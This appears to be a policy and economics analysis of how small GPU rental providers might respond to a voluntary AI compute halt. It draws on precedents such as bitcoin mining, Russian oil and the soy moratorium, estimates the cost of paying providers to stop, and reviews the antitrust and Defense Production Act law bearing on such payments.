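Bitcoin is close to the easiest possible case for replacing withdrawn capacity, because the network accepts work from any machine and pays for it without a contract. GPU customers, by contrast, have to move their data, adapt their software and trust a new supplier with both. The displaced Chinese machines also resumed mining elsewhere, whereas large cloud companies that wanted a halt to succeed would presumably not sell their chips to providers outside it.

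Chip smuggling is the closest case to GPU rental because the goods are the same. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Many companies there still wanted them, so anyone who could deliver them could charge more. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of the chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules. Servers with eight B200 chips were selling there for about 50% more than in the United States. In several of the earlier scenarios, a halt would raise GPU rents by at least that much.

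Estimates of how many chips were smuggled are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. For comparison, the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips that year. Epoch AI, in the figures described earlier, estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although this may miss some smuggled chips. Smuggling was profitable and persistent, but it replaced only part of the supply that the controls cut off.

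In September 2024 the Financial Times found small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight Nvidia A100s, an older restricted chip, for about $6 an hour, while small American providers charged about $10. The A100s in China may have arrived before the controls, and weak local demand could explain some of the difference. But the prices show that small operators were still renting out restricted hardware two years after the controls began and had enough of it to compete for customers.

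A smuggler has to obtain chips, get them across a border and risk prison, while a provider that stays out of a voluntary halt already has its chips installed and would break no law by leaving them on. If a premium of about 50% is enough to attract smugglers, a similar rise in rental prices should be more than enough for a provider that already had reason to keep running at the old price. The comparison is weak evidence of how the many companies that never considered smuggling would act, and some of them might also respect a voluntary halt.

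### The companies that left Russian oil in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Shell, BP, TotalEnergies and other large companies said they would stop buying Russian oil. Some tanker owners stopped carrying it. The European Union did not ban most seaborne imports of Russian crude until 5 December, so for about nine months many European companies avoided it by choice. Fear of later sanctions also influenced them, and some could not find a bank to finance a cargo.

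Their withdrawal made Russian oil cheap for everyone else. Urals, Russia's main export grade, had usually sold within a dollar or two of Brent, the international benchmark. By April it was more than $30 a barrel cheaper. Even Shell bought a cargo on 4 March at $28.50 below Brent, a discount worth about $20 million on a typical load of 700,000 barrels. It apologised four days later, after public criticism, and promised to stop. A little-known small trading company would have faced much less criticism.

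Indian refiners, which had bought almost no Russian crude before the war, became the main new customers and were taking about a million barrels a day by June. China also bought more. Russian oil output fell by roughly a million barrels a day in April but recovered most of that by July, so other buyers replaced almost all the lost sales in four or five months.

The ships carrying Russian oil came partly from owners who had never left the trade. Greek companies could still legally carry the oil, and they increased their share of the trade. Other ships came from new and little-known companies that bought old tankers, many near the end of their working lives. The price of a 15-year-old medium-sized tanker roughly doubled during 2022. Estimates of the resulting "shadow fleet" range from several hundred ships to more than a thousand, depending on the definition.

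The withdrawal stopped being purely voluntary in December 2022, when the EU embargo took effect and the G7 countries let their companies ship Russian crude to other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. By late 2025 the EU had sanctioned more than 500 tankers. The fleet's later growth is therefore evidence about evading the law, while the withdrawals in the spring and summer of 2022 are closer to what a voluntary AI halt would involve.

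The oil trade's assets were expensive, long-lived and easy to resell, which makes it more like GPU rental in this respect than bitcoin is. An owner that left the Russian trade could sell an old ship at a high price to a company that had stayed. A GPU provider that joined a halt could similarly sell or sublet its machines to an outsider, and the amount of AI computing would not fall. A halt request would therefore need to cover the machines as well as their owner.

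The oil case also involved a powerful seller, Russia, which depended on the income and had a strong reason to help find replacement buyers and ships. No single government or company would have as large a stake in finding new providers for halted AI work, although a large AI developer that refused to stop might come close.

### A soy pact that held for nearly twenty years

The best example of a voluntary withdrawal that lasted is Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium. In 2006, facing boycott threats and a Greenpeace campaign, the largest soy traders promised to stop buying soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The final version of the pact excluded soy from land cleared after July 2008. Members bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, according to *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026). The share of new soy fields that directly replaced forest fell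 from almost a third before the pact to close to zero afterwards.

Traders outside the soy pact could have profited by buying rejected soy at a discount. But Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in markets under the pact and in nearby markets it did not cover. Farmers had little need to clear more land, because between 9.7 and 15 million hectares suitable for soy had already lost their forest before the pact's cut-off date. They more than tripled the Amazon's soy area, mostly on such land. The pact excluded only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land that owners had cleared legally.

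Members therefore gave up little by joining, and outsiders had little to gain. The pact also had a single monitoring system that checked individual properties, so a trader could easily tell which farms to avoid. Rausch and colleagues credit the pact with saving 1.8 million hectares of forest in its first ten years, though they accept that some clearing may have moved to other regions such as the Cerrado savanna. They have a stake in the question, because WWF-Switzerland funded the research and WWF's Brazilian branch has joined the court case over the pact.

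Brazil's soy moratorium ended when membership became expensive. Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, passed a law that denied signatories tax breaks and access to public land from 1 January 2026. The traders' association, which represents Cargill, Bunge and other large traders, announced on 25 December 2025 that it was leaving, according to Mongabay's *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat* (2026). Any company could have stayed in and given up the tax breaks. By July none was still listed as a signatory, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

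In August, Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the state laws but also found the pact itself constitutional, according to Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (2026). Companies can still make such a promise, though states can impose a financial cost on those that do. Pressure from customers had probably weakened as well. European buyers, whose demands the pact was meant to satisfy, now take less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*.

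In the cartel model's terms, the tax laws broke internal stability. Even very large members left, which limits the argument that a company's size keeps it in the pact. A large trader could count on the others leaving too, so it had no functioning pact left to protect. Rausch and colleagues forecast that about 1.4 million more hectares of forest will be cleared over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million.

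A halt on one named model, or on very large training runs, would be the closest AI equivalent to the soy traders' withdrawal, since most small providers would keep nearly all their business. A total halt would be much harder to sustain because it would leave GPU providers with nothing to sell, whereas soy traders kept buying the great majority of the crop.

### A research pause with little money at stake

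In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. Historians know of no laboratory that broke the pause, which lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work.

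The pause was voluntary, and scientists who ignored it could have published first. But few laboratories had the skills, their leaders knew one another, and many depended on the same public funders, who supported the pause. The scientists kept their salaries and could work on other experiments in the meantime. They also knew when to expect a decision, because a conference was planned.

Almost nobody was making money from recombinant DNA when scientists paused some experiments with it in 1974. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique that November, during the pause, and eventually shared more than $200 million in licence fees with the University of California. Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, opened in 1976. The following year, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a University of California laboratory used a piece of bacterial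 DNA that the US government had not yet approved for such work. This breached government guidelines issued after the pause, and it is only one incident, but it fits the idea that restraint became harder as the commercial stakes rose.

An indebted GPU provider is more like the competitors in the insulin race than the laboratories that joined the 1974 DNA pause. It would lose its income from the first day of a halt, has no other work to switch to, and may not know the people making the request. There are also hundreds of neoclouds. Including a near date for a joint decision in the request would copy one feature of the DNA pause with little drawback, if the emergency allowed it.

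### How fast and how completely outsiders fill a gap

| Case | Kind of withdrawal | What outsiders replaced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | Ban | All of it | About 8 months |
| AI chips for China | Ban | Part of it | Still incomplete after 3 years |
| Russian oil, to December 2022 | Mostly voluntary | Nearly all of it | 4–5 months |
| Amazon soy | Voluntary | Very little | Pact lasted nearly 20 years |
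| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary | Nothing known | Pause lasted 7 months |

Profit explains these differences better than legal backing does. Outsiders moved in where they could earn much more than before, and stayed away where there was little to earn. Legal backing doesn't fit the results, since both bans leaked and two of the voluntary withdrawals held. Five well-known cases can't prove that profit was the cause. The soy and DNA agreements also had few members, strong outside pressure or both, which could have helped them hold.

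How quickly outsiders filled the gap depended on where the replacement equipment came from. Tankers already at sea could take Russian cargoes within weeks. Mining machines had to be shipped to other countries and connected to power, which took months. New AI chips had to come through a supply chain that the United States was trying to block, so they never fully closed the gap.

Outsiders would have to rely on the machines they already own. Few of those were idle in 2026, so outsiders could not replace most of the computing power lost in a halt of one or two months. They would mainly keep their own machines running and sell the computing power to whoever paid most.

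Losing 70% of capacity for two months could do much to slow the largest training runs, even if every small provider stayed open. But if the halt were meant to leave a rogue AI nowhere to run, a few hundred open providers could defeat it. Bitcoin mining is a warning here, since China still had about a fifth of the world's mining shortly after its measured share had been zero.

Once replacement buyers and ships existed, the companies that had left Russian oil could not have restored the old market just by persuading a few outsiders to stop. An AI halt would likewise be easiest to hold in its first days, before displaced customers had moved and outsiders had borrowed against their new income. Those who withdrew did not pay outsiders to join them in any of the five cases, so it is unknown whether paying them that early would have changed the result.

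## What would it cost to pay small providers to stop?

A government or a large company could pay small providers to join a halt, though the law limits who may do so. Keeping a stopped provider solvent costs much less than matching the profit it could make by operating during a shortage.

### Three levels of payment

The figures below come from the earlier 1,000-GPU example, in which H100s rent for $2.74 an hour.

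| Payment | What it covers | Per GPU per month | 100,000 GPUs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Fixed costs and loan payments | $1,034 | $103 million |
| Income | Earlier rental income, less avoidable costs | $1,425 | $143 million |
| Matching | What an outsider earns if rents double | $3,025 | $303 million |

With the survival payment, the provider could stay closed as long as the payments continued. But it would earn $391 more per GPU each month by running at the old price, and $1,991 more if rents doubled. The survival payment helps a provider that wants to stop but can't afford to. A provider that looks only at profit would take the payment and stop if rents fell below about $2.07 an hour, because running would then lose money.

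A debt-free competitor would need only $350 per GPU to survive. If the payer reimbursed each firm's actual costs, the borrower would get three times as much for switching off the same machine. A flat rate wouldn't reward debt, but it would give the debt-free firm more than it needs.

The income payment leaves the provider as well off as before the halt, except for any customers who never return. A provider loses no income from a customer that halts but keeps paying under a take-or-pay contract, so the payer should deduct whatever that customer still pays.

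The matching payment rises as more GPUs stop, because each one that stops makes the rest more valuable. In the earlier price formula, rents double if outsiders hold 30% of the original capacity, could serve customers who made up 60% of the original demand, and the two elasticities sum to 1. If payments then took a third of the outsiders' GPUs offline and those GPUs' customers looked for machines elsewhere, rents would reach three times their original level and the matching payment would rise to about $4,600. With two-thirds offline, rents would reach six times their original level and the payment about $9,400. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, since many customers would give up first, but the last few providers would clearly be the most expensive to persuade.

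Persuading customers to wait would be a cheaper way to lower the matching payment. If the demand that outsiders could serve fell from 60% to 30% of the original total, rents would not rise, and the income payment would be enough. For 100,000 GPUs, that would save $160 million a month.

### How the bill changes with the chips

H100s are now among the cheaper data-centre chips to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives the median advertised price of each chip type in November. The next table applies the same method to those prices. It assumes that providers rent out every type 80% of the time and that avoidable hourly costs are $0.10 for the RTX 4090 (a gaming card), $0.20 for the A100, $0.30 for the H100 and H200, and $0.50 for the B200 and B300.

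| GPU | Advertised price per hour | Income payment, 100,000 GPUs per month | Matching payment, 100,000 GPUs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $22 million | $50 million |
| A100 | $1.94 | $102 million | $215 million |
| H100 | $3.92 | $211 million | $440 million |
| H200 | $4.61 | $252 million | $521 million |
| B200 | $7.99 | $437 million | $904 million |
| B300 | $9.32 | $515 million | $1,059 million |

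The income payment for H100s is 48% higher here than in the example, which used the price of completed rentals. A payer that relied on advertised prices would probably overpay by a similar margin. The B200 costs about twice as much to keep idle as the H100 but does somewhat more than twice as much work, so removing a given amount of computing power costs about the same with either chip.

The total cost depends more on the number of GPUs than on their type. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data on 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners outside China. At the example's rates, paying for all 3.36 million would cost about $3.5 billion a month for survival, $4.8 billion for income and $10.2 billion for matching. These totals overstate the cost of a programme aimed at GPU rental, because many of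 the owners use their chips themselves. For comparison, neoclouds' revenue was about $3 billion a month at the end of 2025, before electricity costs, and has grown since.

Paying marketplace hosts would add little to the cost. The host in the earlier example keeps about $790 a month from eight gaming cards, so replacing the income of 10,000 such hosts would cost $7.9 million a month, though dealing with that many people would be harder than finding the money.

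### Payments that could start within hours

In an emergency that leaves only hours to act, the most useful arrangement is one already in place, such as a standby contract. Under this contract, a provider receives a small regular fee for promising to switch off on request and a larger payment for the time it spends switched off.

Such a contract could be cheap because the provider sells its promise before a shortage exists. Suppose a provider sees a 2% chance each year of a two-month halt in which rents would double. If the contract paid $1,425 per GPU for each month of the halt, the provider would earn $1,600 less per GPU each month than it would by running, or $3,200 less over the whole halt. At a 2% chance, that is an expected loss of $64 a year, which a fee of slightly more than $5 a month per GPU would cover. For 100,000 GPUs, the fees would total $6.4 million a year, or $32 million if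 the provider puts the chance at 10%. A payer that waited until rents had doubled would have to pay an extra $160 million for each month of the halt.

The provider might still break its promise once rents had doubled, because losing a $64 fee would not deter a firm that could gain $3,200 by keeping its machines running. The contract would therefore need a means of physical enforcement, such as permission for the provider's data-centre landlord to cut power to the machines. Signing early also gives the provider time to get its lenders' consent and to change its customer contracts to allow a suspension, neither of which is possible on the day of the emergency.

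Standby contracts would also need regular price updates. Using Ornn's index, Tunguz found that B200 rents rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, without a halt. A payment fixed in March would have been far too low by mid-April. Tying the payment to the average rent over the three months before a halt would keep it current without letting the halt drive it up.

Without standby contracts, a payer could announce an hourly rate and let providers claim it later. The income payment is $1.95 per GPU-hour when spread over all 730 hours of a month. Providers would have to trust the payer to honour claims, and they might trust a government more readily than a competitor.

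For several years, Texas has paid bitcoin miners to stop on short notice. During a heatwave in August 2023, the mining company Riot cut its electricity use by more than 95% at times of peak demand. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023) lists $24.2 million in credits for selling electricity back to the grid and $7.4 million for taking part in demand-response programmes, which reward customers for using less when supply is short. Riot sold $8.6 million of bitcoin that month. In September it earned $11 million in credits from reselling power and $9 million from bitcoin sales, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024).

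In an earlier month, July 2022, these payments were about five times the value of the bitcoins Riot gave up. Riot received $9.5 million for not using 11,717 megawatt-hours, about 14% of its normal consumption, according to Fortune (2022). That is $811 per megawatt-hour. Riot produced 318 bitcoins instead of the 402 it would have made at full power, a loss of about $1.8 million.

The same rate would not persuade a GPU provider to stop. An H100 and its cooling use about one kilowatt, so $811 per megawatt-hour is $0.81 per GPU-hour, less than half the income payment. In Texas, the money came from other electricity users, who needed the power Riot had bought in advance under long-term contracts urgently enough to pay a high price for it. A GPU provider would have nothing to resell, because nobody else uses a GPU left idle in a halt. Miners also stop for only a few hours at a time and have no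 customers to lose. The Texas experience is therefore good evidence that firms will switch off quickly for money under rules they already know, but weak evidence about a halt lasting weeks.

### Loan pauses, auctions and purchases

The payer would spend less if lenders paused principal repayments. In the example, $684 of the $1,034 survival payment goes to the lender. If the payer covered only the interest, which starts at $233, the survival payment would drop to $583 per GPU, or $58 million a month for 100,000 GPUs. The payer could make the pause conditional on the machines staying off, though the provider would still owe the principal later. Lenders might need days or weeks to agree, but a provider that stops today may not have a loan payment due for several weeks.

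In a reverse auction, providers bid the amount they would accept for stopping, and the buyer takes the best offers. *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) studies an auction that the US government held in 2003 to shrink the Pacific coast trawling fleet. Officials ranked each bid by the vessel's past revenue relative to the price its owner asked, and accepted bids until they had spent $46 million. They retired 91 of the 108 vessels offered, at an average of about $505,000 each. The retired vessels had earned 40% of the trawl fleet's revenue the year before.

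The government invited bids on 18 July and had removed the vessels by 4 December. At that speed, a two-month halt would end before the auction did. An auction would be more useful before a halt, to set the fee for standby contracts.

Providers would know more than the buyer about what their machines could earn. *Fisheries Buybacks* points out that a price per vessel or per ton misses much of what makes one boat more productive than another. A flat price per GPU would likewise appeal most to providers with unreliable machines or few customers. Capping bids might make this worse. In laboratory experiments, Hellerstein and other researchers found shortcomings in the caps that conservation auctions place on the rent landowners may request. In a halt, a cap would exclude the providers who earn the most from their customers and so have the strongest reason to keep running.

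Buying the GPUs outright would let the buyer decide whether they run. At mid-2025 prices, 100,000 new H100s would have cost about $3.1 billion, equal to 22 months of income payments or ten months of matching payments, though the buyer could recover part of that by selling the GPUs after the halt. Purchase therefore suits a very long halt, or owners who already want to leave the business. It would also be slow, because most lenders would first have to release their claims on the machines.

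Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, proposes that the US Congress turn data centres left stranded by a financial crash into a public cloud. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI firms and wants the public to get something in return for any relief, such as shares in the companies. In a halt, a government could likewise take shares in the providers it pays to stop. An owner whose shares were almost worthless would give up little by handing some over, and the public would gain if the company recovered.

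### Paying for machines that were idle anyway

A payer can easily buy a reduction that never happens. The US energy regulator, FERC, found a clear case at a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, which normally generated nearly all its own electricity. In 2007 the mill joined a programme that paid customers for using less grid electricity than usual. The grid operator measured the mill's usual consumption, known as its baseline, over five days. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts during those days and spent $120,000 on electricity from the grid, which made it look like a large grid customer.

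The mill then turned its generator back up and offered a "reduction" on every working day for more than six months. Because the operator accepted nearly every offer, it never measured a new baseline. Electricity customers in New England paid $3.34 million for cuts that did not happen. The mill received $2.84 million of that, and intermediaries received the rest. The company admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return its share and pay a $10 million penalty, a total of $12.8 million, but FERC accepted $3.04 million because the company was bankrupt.

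FERC also fined another paper mill $5 million, the consultancy behind the plan $7.5 million and its head $1.25 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The Maine journalist Turkel reported the consultancy's reply that it had broken no rules and that the programme had a design flaw and had since ended.

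A GPU provider could inflate its baseline by renting idle machines to a friendly company for a few weeks. To guard against this, the payer could set the baseline from bank records of customers' payments over a long period that ended before anyone knew of the programme. It should also pay in arrears, after checking that the provider has complied, because the Rumford case shows how little a regulator may recover from a bankrupt firm.

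GPUs that were idle before the halt are harder to price. Their owners lose no existing income by keeping them off, so a lower rate would be reasonable. The payer still wants them off, because customers displaced from a provider's busy GPUs would probably rent the idle ones instead.

Some of the money would go to owners who would have stopped anyway, out of fear or because their customers had halted. The US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to stop planting crops on environmentally sensitive land, shows how expensive this can be. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* compares land whose owners narrowly won the programme's auction with land whose owners narrowly lost. The payment did not change how three out of four narrow winners used their land. If the same were true of GPU providers, an income payment of $1,425 per GPU would cost $5,700 for each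 GPU that would otherwise have kept running.

The study proposes scoring bids partly on how much a payment is likely to change the owner's behaviour. That would be hard to do quickly, and it would penalise the most cooperative providers, who might then regret having offered to stop. Paying a willing provider also isn't always a waste, because in a long halt the firm in the example would run out of cash without the payment.

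### Hold-outs

A provider has reason to refuse an offer if it expects a better one later. Suppose the owners of 90,000 GPUs accept the income payment, and the owners of the last 10,000 demand the matching payment. Meeting that demand would cost an extra $16 million a month. If the other owners then insisted on the same rate, the total extra cost would be $160 million a month.

The payer could put that promise into its contracts, so that anyone who signed early would automatically receive any higher rate offered later. Raising the rate would then be so expensive that hold-outs could believe the payer would refuse. A bonus for signing on the first day would also help. The payer could approach the largest providers first, much as the notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest moving the largest clusters into monitored sites within 10 days and the next largest over the following 30 days.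 According to the notes, such stages give owners more time to hide chips. They would also give small providers time to see what the large ones had been paid.

In the Pacific trawling auction, hold-outs did little damage because the government could leave the 17 most expensive bidders fishing. A halt meant to leave a rogue AI no hardware to run on would need the most expensive providers to stop too.

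The trawlers that stayed also benefited from the departures. For each percentage point of capacity that left a port, the remaining vessels' revenue rose by 1.4% on average, according to Strabo and colleagues. A federal loan covered $36 million of the programme's cost, and the remaining fleet had to repay it through a levy on its catch, which was 5% of revenue for trawlers. Fishers approved the plan with 85% of the vote. A similar levy on GPU providers that stayed outside the halt would need a law, and it would barely affect their decisions, because it would take only $160 a month from the $3,200 that each GPU would bring in if rents doubled.

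### New entrants who come for the money

Past programmes that paid businesses to stop often lost part of their effect because others took their place. Between 1995 and 1998, the US government spent $24.4 million to remove 79 fishing vessels from New England waters. GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a study for the US Congress, found that 62 previously inactive vessels then began fishing. Based on their size and engine power, these vessels could replace more than two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought, though by 1998 they were catching only a tenth as much as the removed vessels had. Nine of the 54 sellers who answered a survey had used the money to buy another vessel and return to fishing.

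A buyback in the Bering Sea had more lasting results. The government paid $90.2 million for nine of the 30 factory trawlers there, and owners scrapped eight of them. The law also barred additional trawlers from entering. The remaining owners formed a cooperative that guaranteed each member a share of the catch, which ended the race to fish, and then withdrew four more vessels. GAO compared the two programmes and concluded that lasting reductions depend on whether fishers come back.

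*Buybacks in fisheries*, by Squires, Joseph and Groves, lists a register of eligible vessels and limits on new entry among the conditions that should exist before a buyback begins. For GPUs, the payer could register chips by serial number and pay only for those that were earning rent before a fixed date. Managers of the Pacific fishery did something similar when they based future catch quotas only on fishing up to 2003, so fishing more after that could not earn anyone a larger quota. A GPU payer can't stop new providers from entering the market during a voluntary halt, but the wait for new servers is long enough that few could set up during a short one.

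A permanent programme would be more vulnerable. OECD's *Reducing Fishing Capacity* lists fishers' expectations among the things that can undermine buyback schemes, and Squires and colleagues cite research suggesting that fishers buy extra boats if they expect a later buyback. A standby contract could have the same effect on GPU rental, because lenders would treat the promised payments as security and offer larger loans. The programme might then increase the number of GPUs outside the large clouds. Capping the total number of GPUs under contract would reduce that risk.

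Owners can also stop in one place and expand in another. *USDA Land Retirement Programs* (Hellerstein, 2006) reports an estimate by the economist JunJie Wu that farmers brought about 21 acres into crop production for every 100 that the Conservation Reserve Program retired. The economists Roberts and Bucholtz found no such effect in the same data. They argued that poor land moves in and out of farming more often anyway, and that the programme happened to enrol a lot of it. In *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (2005), Wu replied that their central point did not fit the programme's rules and data. A later study of individual farms, *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, found that farmers who enrolled only part of their land typically converted 25% of their uncropped land to crops as a result.

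That last finding is the most relevant to GPU providers, which could accept payment to idle one site and move its customers to another. The contract should therefore cover every GPU the owner controls, including those held by related companies, and forbid selling or lending the registered chips during the halt.

Repeat payments can become a large part of the bill. The US animal-health agency, APHIS (2024), reports paying nearly $1.1 billion to more than 1,200 producers for poultry lost to bird flu from 2022 to late 2024. A third of that, over $365 million, went to 67 commercial farms that had been infected at least twice. To be eligible for compensation again, an infected commercial farm must now pass a biosecurity audit before it restocks. The agency has also ruled out compensation for certain birds that owners bring into infected zones. A GPU payer could similarly refuse to cover machines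 that a provider bought after the emergency began, and require a security audit before paying for a second halt.

### Checking that the GPUs are off

Small data centres are hard to spot from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size has unusually large cooling equipment for its building. In the one test they cite, image-recognition software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as many hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

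Payment makes this problem much easier, because a provider has to reveal its machines to claim the money. The payer can also require the provider to prove that the machines are off. An inspector could match the serial numbers to the register, disconnect the power and seal the racks. Electricity readings could then show whether anyone switched the machines back on. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even where other monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point.

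A small provider often rents space in a shared building, so the inspector would need electricity readings for each rack rather than for the whole building. A provider might also present broken GPUs for payment and run the working ones elsewhere. Testing a random sample before sealing the racks would catch most such attempts.

For the 1,000-GPU provider, even $20,000 a month in inspections would add only 1.4% to an income payment of $1.4 million. A visit to a marketplace host could cost more than the $790 it was meant to protect. The payer would do better to pay the platforms to stop listing AI jobs and to compensate each host based on the platform's rental records. A host could still take the money and rent out its cards privately.

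## Who could lawfully pay for a halt?

The large clouds could easily afford to keep small providers solvent for a month or two. According to Ramzanali, five of the biggest US technology companies planned to invest about $700 billion in 2026, or $58 billion a month. Survival payments for all the leading AI chips that smaller owners hold would cost about $3.5 billion a month. But the large clouds compete with small providers, and companies that pay rivals to stop working risk violating competition law. Governments have more legal freedom to pay, though the US government would rarely owe providers anything, even if it ordered them to close.

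### The Irish beef case

In the late 1990s Ireland had more beef-processing plants than it needed. A study for the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six and having the companies that stayed compensate those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister gave similar advice. In 2002 the ten largest processors, which together had about 93% of the market, formed a society to carry out a version of this plan.

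Some beef processors would close plants with about a quarter of the industry's capacity. The others would compensate them through a levy of €2 on each animal they processed, or €11 on animals above their usual number. Companies that left would scrap their plants or sell them mainly abroad, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and stay out of the Irish market for two years.

The society argued that it was responding to a crisis and that the remaining plants could still meet demand. The European Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). It held that the object of the plan was to restrict competition, so nobody had to prove that the plan had done harm. A good motive made no difference, because an agreement can pursue a legitimate aim and still have the object of restricting competition. EU law expects each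 company to decide its conduct independently. The court also objected that the €11 levy would discourage the remaining companies from growing and that the rules on closed plants would keep new competitors out. It did not accept the temporary nature of some of these restrictions as a defence.

The society could still have asked for an exemption, but it dropped that claim in 2011, according to the CCPC (2011), Ireland's competition regulator.

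A fund set up by Amazon, Microsoft and Google to pay neoclouds to switch off would look much like the beef plan. Any payer would want to ban the sale of idle GPUs during the halt, and that ban would resemble the restrictions on the closed plants. A government could put such a ban in its own contracts, but competitors who agreed on one would take a serious legal risk. The advice of a ministerial task force did not protect the beef processors.

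The large clouds would have one good argument that their case differs from that of the beef companies. The beef companies that stayed open expected higher profits, but the large clouds would also be closed, and would lose far more from closing than they paid the small providers. That argument would fail if the large clouds reopened first and kept paying small providers to stay shut.

### Whether safety can justify a joint halt in the United States

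Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements among competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint AI pause as illegal per se.

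Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so a claim that competition itself is too dangerous belongs in Congress, even if the danger is real. Companies defending a joint halt would have to make much the same claim about AI computing.

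In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus petrol from independent refiners that had nowhere to store it and would otherwise have sold it cheaply. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court held that these purchases were illegal. It also rejected the defence that federal officials had known about them and tacitly approved. An informal request from the White House would therefore give large cloud companies little protection if they paid small providers to halt.

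Customers who win a case under the Sherman Act can collect three times their losses, and each participant in the violation can be liable for the whole sum. A small provider that joined an unlawful halt could in theory owe more than its GPUs are worth.

A court might still accept a short emergency halt. The engineers' rule was permanent and applied to simple projects as well as dangerous ones, while a halt would respond to one identified danger and then end. Felstead adds that the harm from AI would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause. A judge would also be reluctant to order machines back on during the emergency. The greater risk is a claim for damages a year or two later, when the danger may look smaller.

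### Stopping alone and stopping together

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Amazon can switch off its own machines for its own reasons. Felstead sees little legal risk in a pause that each company decides on separately. If Microsoft stopped the next day because it feared the same danger, that alone would not prove an agreement.

The request to everyone else is riskier. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat one company's essay as an offer and another's response as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief executive had written that some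 safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

If that theory succeeds, a public appeal from large cloud companies could count as an offer, and each provider that switched off could seem to have accepted it. A company would be safer announcing that it had stopped and explaining the danger, without making its decision depend on what others did. But a conditional promise is more likely to persuade competitors, because it assures them that they won't stop alone. Felstead notes the same difficulty with commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, which make a pause more effective but also help to prove that an agreement exists.

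A large cloud that paid a neocloud to stop would be making a contract with a competitor, so it would not be acting alone. A charitable foundation that rents out no GPUs would be in a better legal position, unless it was only passing on the large clouds' money. A customer could also keep paying for machines it had chosen to leave idle, as some take-or-pay contracts already require.

Lobbying is the one thing the large clouds may safely do together. Since Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961), US competition law has generally allowed competitors to campaign jointly for government action. They could ask Congress to order a halt and fund it through a levy on themselves, like the one the remaining Pacific trawlers paid.

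### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 for mobilising industry, lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors. It has four main steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.
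2. An official acting for the president must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to do so.
3. The government announces and chairs the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, and keeps a full record of them.
4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.

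Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state competition claims. The defence covers only actions within the agreement's scope, so the agreement should mention any payments. The company has to prove that it qualifies.

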